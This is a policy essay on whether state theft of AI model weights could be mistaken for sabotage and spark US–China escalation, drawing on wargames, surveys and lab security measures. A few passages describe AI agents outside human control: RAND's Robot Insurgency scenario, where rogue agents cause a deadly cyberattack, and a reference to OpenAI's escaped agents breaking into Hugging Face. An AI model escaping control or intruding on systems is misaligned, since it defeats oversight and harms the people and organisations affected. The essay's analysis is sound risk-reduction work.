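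The 2023 study by Schneider and colleagues, which involved 580 players in 115 teams, comes closer. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally matched rival, in one low-intensity and one higher-intensity scenario. The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system and a weakness in their own. The second group had only the way in, the third only the weakness, and the fourth neither.

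The researchers wanted to test three predictions from earlier work: fear of losing control might lead teams to strike first, uncertainty about what hacking could do might make them cautious, and confidence in their own access might make them aggressive.

The third prediction matched the results best. Having a weakness in their own system gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but having a way into the rival's system encouraged riskier behaviour, including nuclear alerts and "counterforce" campaigns, which aim to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons. Some teams responded to their own weakness by letting lower-ranking commanders launch weapons or by relying on automated launch. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but easier for a war to start by accident.

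This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random and had a control group. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 29 teams. That is enough to detect a large effect, but not to rule out one that leads a few governments in a hundred to strike first, a risk few people would call negligible where nuclear weapons are concerned.

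The game mainly tests pre-positioning, since nobody had stolen anything or done any damage when the teams made their choices. It does not test whether officials mistake a spy for a saboteur, because the researchers told teams about their weakness, whereas a real government would rely on an unfinished investigation.

If the results apply to AI, the state that has broken into a laboratory may be more dangerous than the state that discovers the break-in. A government with access to its rival's training clusters might overestimate its ability to stop the rival's progress, and so take risks elsewhere. The finding about automation could also apply, since a government worried about very fast AI intruders might let software decide when to retaliate.

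Lindsay accepts that some kinds of intrusion could lead to escalation. Schneider and colleagues describe his work with Erik Gartzke on what the two call a cyber commitment problem. A state with secret access to a rival's nuclear command system has an incentive to combine that access with military threats, because it may soon lose the advantage. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists related dangers, including confused decision-making and incentives to misrepresent the balance of power.

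These arguments qualify Lindsay's claim that rivals learn from the contest. A rival learns from the intrusions it detects, but a hidden intrusion can leave it more confident than it should be. The intruder cannot correct that overconfidence without revealing its access and so losing it. In the case of AI, a government might continue a training run because it believed the run was safe from sabotage, while its rival believed it could stop the run at any time. Both might then refuse to compromise.

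### What survey respondents want to retaliate for

Researchers have also asked members of the public how their government should respond to hypothetical attacks, varying the details at random to see which ones affect the answers. These experiments measure the political pressure leaders might face, but not what leaders would do.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. On this view, the means of attack create a firebreak against escalation. If that firebreak is reliable, a saboteur who ruined a data centre by hacking would face less public anger than one who bombed it.

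Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, varied the means of attack, its effects, how certain the government was about who did it, and when the government found out. They expected material damage to affect support for retaliation less than other scholars assumed, and found no evidence that it had any effect. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack. It depended most on how covert the attack was, which they measured by the certainty and timing of attribution.

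*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) examined attribution more closely, using a sample of 2,025 Americans. In one example, given in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), respondents chose between a scenario in which intelligence sources were 70% certain that China had attacked the United States and one in which they were 40% certain that Britain had. Respondents saw the proposed means of retaliation and the chance of escalation, then decided whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but it also depended on the suspected country and the respondent's political party.

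Better investigation makes a government less likely to punish the wrong country, but the result about certainty suggests that it may also increase public pressure to punish the culprit. The effect of the suspect's identity suggests that a Chinese theft from an American laboratory would provoke more anger than the same theft by an ally, even if the evidence were the same.

Suspects usually deny everything, but a victim can still be quite certain who was responsible. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. Responding to a theft with sanctions and some covert hacking would fit that pattern, and is roughly how governments have behaved in the past.

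These experiments all concern attacks, so they tell us more about responses to damage than to theft. The best survey evidence on spying comes from just after the SolarWinds intrusion. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that the public was highly sceptical of retaliation, even though politicians of both parties were calling for it. The article contrasts this with surveys about hypothetical physical attacks on the United States, in which Americans quickly support a response.

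Support was high for responding to even a small attack and low for responding to an enormous espionage campaign, which suggests that people may care more about the kind of act than its size. This comparison is uncertain because the surveys used different wording and SolarWinds was a real event. If the pattern holds, public support for a response to model theft could depend a good deal on whether officials call it "espionage" or "an attack".

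### Exercises about AI

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are closer to the subject. In sessions of about two hours, participants play senior US officials advising the president during a crisis caused by advanced AI. Scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Girven, writing for RAND, presents the exercises as a way to get structured feedback in a policy area that is still largely speculative.

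*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players do not know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

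The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If the attacker was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to preempt China in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to stop it spreading, which would have been hard to combine with confronting China. They considered some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including purely defensive ones such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

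The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action. This gives Buchanan some support, because the players' fear of what might come next affected their response to what had already happened. But the exercise tested reactions to deaths and visible damage, so we can't infer from it how the same people would react to an intruder who had quietly copied some files.

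A second scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, involves no intrusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has achieved AGI. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were more willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

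This result supports an assumption behind much of the argument that model theft could lead to a crisis, namely that officials who think AI will be decisive accept more risk. However, it is only a pattern in a few discussions. RAND did not assign participants their beliefs at random, so the more hawkish ones may have been inclined both to believe in a decisive advantage and to recommend tough measures.

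Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes similar behaviour in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams usually play AI companies and governments such as China and the United States. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has been growing. These players are acting on the motive for preventive war that Mueller described.

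*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports on a randomized experiment using crisis games in early 2023. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. These games may have produced a calmer result than Two Moonshots because of what players believed AI could do. In 2023, they probably thought of it as a tool that makes armed forces somewhat better, not as something that could settle the whole rivalry.

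In July 2026 CSIS ran another exercise, which simulated a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two House committees played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, and the attacker won wherever it had at least three more tokens than the defender. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. It then attacked whatever the Americans had left exposed, and finally the data and AI software used for planning shipments.

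Red Kraken covers disruption, not theft, and it does not test whether the American players would have escalated, because they used their tokens for defence. It does show why access gained in peacetime becomes more alarming in a crisis. Even a three-day delay can matter when an army has to move, and CSIS notes that leaders would meanwhile be trying to tell whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or starting an attack. A copied model would matter much less in those three days than an implant that could shut down the ports.

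### How far the evidence applies to a stolen model

The strongest evidence concerns ordinary espionage. Governments have tolerated a great deal of it, and the SolarWinds hack suggests that the public will too. If an intrusion appeared to be only the theft of a model, the victim would probably respond as governments have to other espionage, with accusations, sanctions and better security, even if the model was very valuable.

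The record of past intrusions is a weaker guide if leaders think losing their lead in AI would be catastrophic. Hardly any past victims believed the stolen information would decide who dominated the world. Lindsay also thinks states choose hacking to avoid escalation. If so, most operations in the record are ones that planners expected the victim to tolerate. A government desperate to stop a rival's training run might choose operations that the rival would find harder to tolerate.

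Games can simulate higher stakes, but players don't suffer the consequences of their decisions. This could make them bolder than real leaders, or more restrained, since they have not spent months afraid or under pressure from voters and generals. Schneider and colleagues note that Thomas Schelling observed participants becoming so absorbed in games that they began to treat them as real or possible. Even if that is right, absorbed players may not make the choices that leaders would.

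Most games have a more basic weakness in their design. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that war games normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, and that the players' backgrounds introduce biases that are hard to measure. By this standard, the 115 teams in the nuclear study deserve much more weight than four runs of Robot Insurgency or a single session with Red Kraken. The RAND exercises are better for learning what officials would want to know than for estimating what they would do.

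Neither Robot Insurgency nor Two Moonshots put players in the position of a government that has found an intruder in a training cluster and cannot tell whether the intruder came to steal or to sabotage. A useful experiment would keep the intrusion the same and randomly vary other facts, such as whether a crisis over Taiwan was under way, whether players believed AI would be decisive, and whether they had access to the rival's clusters. Existing evidence suggests that each of these conditions would make players more aggressive, but it comes from separate studies, and nobody knows what effect the conditions would have together.

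A low average risk could also add up. If each discovered intrusion into a leading laboratory had a 0.5% chance of starting a serious confrontation, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is about 22%. That assumes the risks are equal and independent, which they almost certainly would not be. Most of the danger would probably come from a handful of intrusions discovered during a crisis, and the incident record contains very few of those.

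## Ways to keep a theft from being read as sabotage

A crisis leaves little time to build safeguards or trust, so the measures that could keep a victim from misreading a theft have to be in place beforehand. According to Rebecca Slayton's summary in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan recommends better basic defences, more trust between the most powerful states, and costly signals that make everyone's networks safer. For AI laboratories, the victim is mostly responsible for the defences and the intruder for the signals, while both governments have to build trust.

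### Fewer intruders and better records

Better basic security prevents some intrusions, which leaves fewer to misread. Much of it is ordinary maintenance. Slayton's review repeats Buchanan's observation that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that the owner could in principle have fixed. Stricter measures, such as isolating systems and restricting staff access, slow research.

Better security can reduce the number of intrusions but make each one more alarming, because it stops more of the criminals than of the state intruders. Suppose 100 intruders a year would get into a laboratory. Eighty are criminals and 20 work for states, including 4 who are preparing sabotage. Better defences then keep out all the criminals, half of the saboteurs and half of the other state intruders. Ten still get in, 2 of whom are preparing sabotage. The laboratory is safer, but the chance that any given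 intruder is a saboteur has risen from 4% to 20%.

Good records make those scares easier to interpret. A laboratory can send its logs to a separate system that the training cluster's administrators cannot alter, so an intruder with a stolen administrator's password cannot erase the evidence. Complete logs would show whether the intruder had opened the backups or changed a setting. Logs are no help if the intruder reached the logging system first, or if nobody was monitoring the affected part of the network. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had such gaps in monitoring.

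### Ruling out tampering

An integrity check shows whether anyone has changed a file. The simplest kind uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If even one number in the file changes, so does the fingerprint. At very little cost, a laboratory can calculate a fingerprint when it finishes a model, keep it where an intruder can't reach it, and later check that the stored weights still match.

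| What the laboratory checks | What it compares it with | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | A fingerprint kept elsewhere | Tampering during training |
| Training data | Fingerprints of the files as collected | Harmful material that was there from the start |
| Training code | The version that reviewers approved | A harmful change that the reviewers missed |
| An unfinished training run | A repeat of part of the run | Tampering in the parts nobody repeated |

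An unfinished training run is the hardest to check for tampering because its weights are supposed to keep changing. Engineers can go back to a trusted checkpoint, repeat part of the run with the recorded data, and see whether they get the same weights. Repeating three randomly chosen days of a 30-day run takes a tenth of the computing, but has only a one in ten chance of including any given day on which an intruder interfered. Large runs also rarely repeat exactly, so engineers have to decide how big a difference is suspicious.

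The more tampering a check would catch, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose the laboratory initially sees a 10% chance that the intruder tampered with something. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the check would catch 90% of tampering, but only to about 9% if it would catch 10%. A company that tells its government it found no tampering should therefore also say how likely it was to find any.

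These checks can fail if the laboratory fingerprints a file after the intruder arrived, because the intruder may already have altered it. Even a perfect check covers only what has already happened, so the laboratory still has to find and remove any implant that could be activated later.

### Making sabotage less useful

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy centres on resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it. To discourage a preemptive strike, he suggests that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend and harden the rest, and build in redundancy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related case in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever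 course the technology takes. Their strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

Resilience lets a victim tolerate more suspicion about an intruder's purpose, though it doesn't make that purpose clearer. It also reduces what a rival could gain by striking first.

Protecting checkpoints is probably a laboratory's cheapest form of resilience. If the laboratory copies a checkpoint each week to storage that nobody can overwrite or delete from the training cluster, it loses at most a week of computation when an intruder wipes the cluster, plus the time needed to restart. It should keep the older copies too, since an intruder who quietly corrupted the run a month ago may have corrupted every checkpoint since. However, each copy is another thing to steal. Encrypting the copies and keeping the key elsewhere would reduce that risk, but the laboratory could not use the copies if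 it lost the key.

Dispersing the compute is more expensive and creates more sites to guard. It also conflicts with the strictest protection against theft. In *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe that extreme security measures would probably concentrate a project in few places, leaving it more exposed to a single military attack. A laboratory that keeps everything at one heavily guarded site may reduce its losses from theft but increase the damage a saboteur could do if he got in.

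Putting a data centre's power and cooling controls on their own network, with no link to the training cluster, makes them harder to reach. It also makes it easier to tell whether an intruder meant to steal or sabotage, because a thief looking for weights could no longer end up in the controls by accident. Maintenance would be slower, since equipment suppliers could not log in remotely. Contractors would still bring in laptops and software updates, so the separation would never be complete.

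Mazarr also wants the United States to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools. That could ease the dilemma over sabotage, because a government that can answer an attack in other ways has less need to keep implants in its rival's data centres. Part of the Rideout strategy might worsen it. Frelinger and Mueller recommend developing capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and the adversary might have trouble telling these capabilities from preparations for an attack.

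### Restraint by the intruder

A state that wants only to steal could make its intent easier to see by staying out of systems that hold nothing worth stealing, such as cooling controls. It could also use implants that can copy files but not change them, that accept no new instructions, and that delete themselves after a set date.

A thief has some reason to keep its theft from being read as sabotage, because it gains more if the victim does not retaliate. But an implant that accepts no new instructions will probably stop working when the victim changes its network. Staying out of the victim's control systems also means giving up one way to retaliate, and a state that fears sabotage of its own data centres would be reluctant to do that.

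The victim could verify only part of this restraint. Analysts who capture an implant can study its code and confirm that it only copies data, but they can't show that it is the only implant, and a saboteur would have good reason to leave a harmless one for them to find. An intruder with an administrator's password may not need a destructive implant at all. The attackers of the Ukrainian power grid, for example, switched off substations with the companies' own software.

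A record of many discovered intrusions would be harder to fake. Suppose a state plants something in control systems in one out of every five intrusions. The chance that ten discovered intrusions would include no such implants is about 11%, so ten clean cases would be fair evidence that the state plants them in fewer than one in five. This calculation assumes that defenders are as likely to find an implant in a cooling system as in an office network, but they are probably less likely to find the one in the cooling system.

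Outside investigators could add to such a record. In his reply in the roundtable, Buchanan notes that private researchers have exposed operations that were probably among governments' closest secrets, and that competing security companies often reach the same conclusions. He knows of little precedent for this, since no industry was devoted to exposing human spies during the Cold War. If a state falsely claimed to leave control systems alone, a company with no stake in the dispute might expose the falsehood.

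Buchanan's costly signals are easier to check because the state sends them in public. A government might tell software makers about the zero-days it has been saving for its own hackers, or help spread stronger encryption. Once a maker repairs a flaw, the rival can see that the government has given something up. But the rival cannot see how many other flaws the government has kept, and if AI makes new ones easy to find, giving one up will prove less. The undisclosed discoveries behind the NSA's warning about encryption present a similar choice on a larger scale. Publishing them would let every country repair its encryption, but attackers might exploit them before the repairs were finished.

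### Inquiries, limits and pledges

Once a laboratory has evicted the intruder and secured its checkpoints, its government can question the other side privately before it accuses or punishes anyone. Officials there who knew nothing of the theft, like some in the stolen-checkpoint scenario, would then have time to find out what their own intelligence service had done. A private inquiry would also let their government back down without embarrassment. But it reveals some of what the victim knows and gives the intruder time to hide evidence.

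The suspected government's answer may be worthless. A government that ordered only a theft has reason to deny everything, since an admission would invite sanctions. A government preparing sabotage would deny everything too, so the victim would learn very little from a denial. A confession of theft would not be much more useful, because a saboteur would choose the same excuse.

A victim may learn more by asking for an action. It could demand that the other state withdraw from the control systems of the victim's data centres by a certain date, without asking that state to admit it was ever there. If the known implants then go silent, the victim has learned that the other government controls the intruders and would prefer to avoid a conflict. The victim still would not know whether other implants remained, a doubt that American officials also had after Moonlight Maze.

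Governments could also agree in advance which targets signal an attack, which would supply some of the status quo that Buchanan finds missing. If both sides treated data centre controls and protected backups as off limits, an intruder elsewhere in a laboratory would be less frightening. Such an agreement could be politically awkward, because Washington might seem to accept theft from American companies as normal. It could avoid this by naming only the forbidden targets and continuing to prosecute thieves. Training clusters would fit such a list poorly, because the same access often allows both theft and sabotage. A rule for clusters would have to forbid acts, such as altering or deleting files, and the victim could confirm a breach only after the damage was done.

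Mazarr goes further, proposing that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that Washington make this its official doctrine. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for other steps, such as working together against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment could change what a state prefers to do when it thinks its survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which lets each side see that the other is complying. Verification suits limits on building large data centres better than a ban on sabotage, because satellites can photograph a construction site, but no inspection could prove that a state has no hidden access to someone else's network.

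A pledge might still restrain intelligence agencies, which would need their leaders to overrule official doctrine before planting anything destructive. An implant discovered in a cooling system would also be a broken promise, which nobody could excuse as routine. The pledge would lower suspicion while both sides kept it but make any breach more alarming, so a government that doesn't fully control its own hackers should be wary of making such a pledge.

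### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". Economic officials had previously discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could matter more than the AI channel if a theft had already led to threats of force.

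These are early steps, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later the public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

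Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they remained far apart on AI chips and export controls. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

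As Bessent described it, the channel would let each side warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, so it is better suited to accidents than to theft. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, a prompt American warning could have explained the intrusion before Chinese investigators drew their own conclusions. A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is also fairly believable, because a saboteur would not want to draw attention to the operation.

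Even after an accident, a government has reasons to wait. It may not yet know what happened, and admitting fault could bring demands for compensation or new restrictions on its companies. If either government used the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, the other would probably discount its later warnings.

After a theft, the victim would be the one to use the channel, and the thief would have strong reasons to stay silent. Neither government's published wording on the channel mentions stealing models or sabotaging laboratories, and there is no public sign that they have discussed a pledge against sabotage. The channel would at least let a victim inquire privately.

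### Secrecy and a rival's fears

Measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory also make it harder for a rival to know what is happening inside. The rival may fear a hidden breakthrough if it cannot copy the leading model or tell how good that model is.

*The Manhattan Trap* contains a strong version of this argument. Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions to those who favour a race: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Rivals who can steal from an American project may then keep pace, which would deny the United States the lead it was racing for, and rivals who can't may attack the project before it is finished. Hiding the project would avoid this dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman think China would notice its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements.

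It seems to follow that some theft helps to keep the peace. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build ASI, and do not recommend tolerating theft. In their example, each of two states gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then refrain unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to be racing, so they believe verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. This result depends on their assumption that a lone winner would gain little. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 50%, and imperfect verification would be much less reassuring.

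Some spies have defended their work on similar grounds. Ted Hall, a young American physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, said in 1944 that he wanted to keep it from being "subjected to blackmail". Fifty years later he suggested that he might have helped to prevent an atomic war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives reasons to doubt that such theft is calming. Stolen technology may have made the Soviet Union feel safer, but it also seems to have made Stalin bolder. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the historian David Holloway estimates that it would have taken until 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that his new bomb would deter the Americans.

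Discovering a spy can also damage diplomacy. The exposure of the physicist Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chance that governments would put nuclear weapons under international control. A similar discovery at an AI laboratory could wreck talks about incident channels or pledges just when both sides needed them. Theft reassures only the thief, and a victim who detects it has to worry that the same access could be used for sabotage.

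The essay concludes that espionage will probably make AI more dangerous on balance, mainly because it increases enmity. It draws on two mathematical models of technology races, and enmity increases the danger in both. In the model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, an accident is most likely when rivals are hostile, know about each other's projects and are close together in the race. In the model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one, because a rival that is far behind may take more safety risks to catch up.

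A reader's comment below the essay reasonably objects that a state that knows nothing about its rival's progress would be prudent to assume the rival is at least as advanced, and might then consider drastic steps outside the race, such as an attack. Models that cover only how carefully each side develops its AI omit this possibility.

A government can also reduce a rival's uncertainty by disclosing some information without letting anyone into its networks. On 11 August 1945, five days after bombing Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers still found it a useful guide, and spies filled some of the gaps. For AI, a government might publish how much compute a project uses and how its models perform on agreed tests, while guarding the weights and research methods.

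Katzke and Futerman think that some of this openness would reveal almost nothing new, since satellites can already see large data centres. Inspections are harder to accept. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals too much. One remedy they suggest is to keep the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of the clusters learn little about the military systems. But data centres are an imperfect guide to AI progress, and a government could hold back its best model from the published tests.

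For now, the case for protecting the weights seems stronger than the case for tolerating theft. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. A rival that holds this view has little reason to attack a laboratory just because it can no longer steal its weights. The balance would change if the rival came to believe it was about to lose permanently. Openness might not help then, since an accurate account of the leader's progress would confirm the rival's fears. The rival would want assurance about how the leader meant to use its advantage, so Mazarr suggests that the United States also show restraint in using new AI capabilities.
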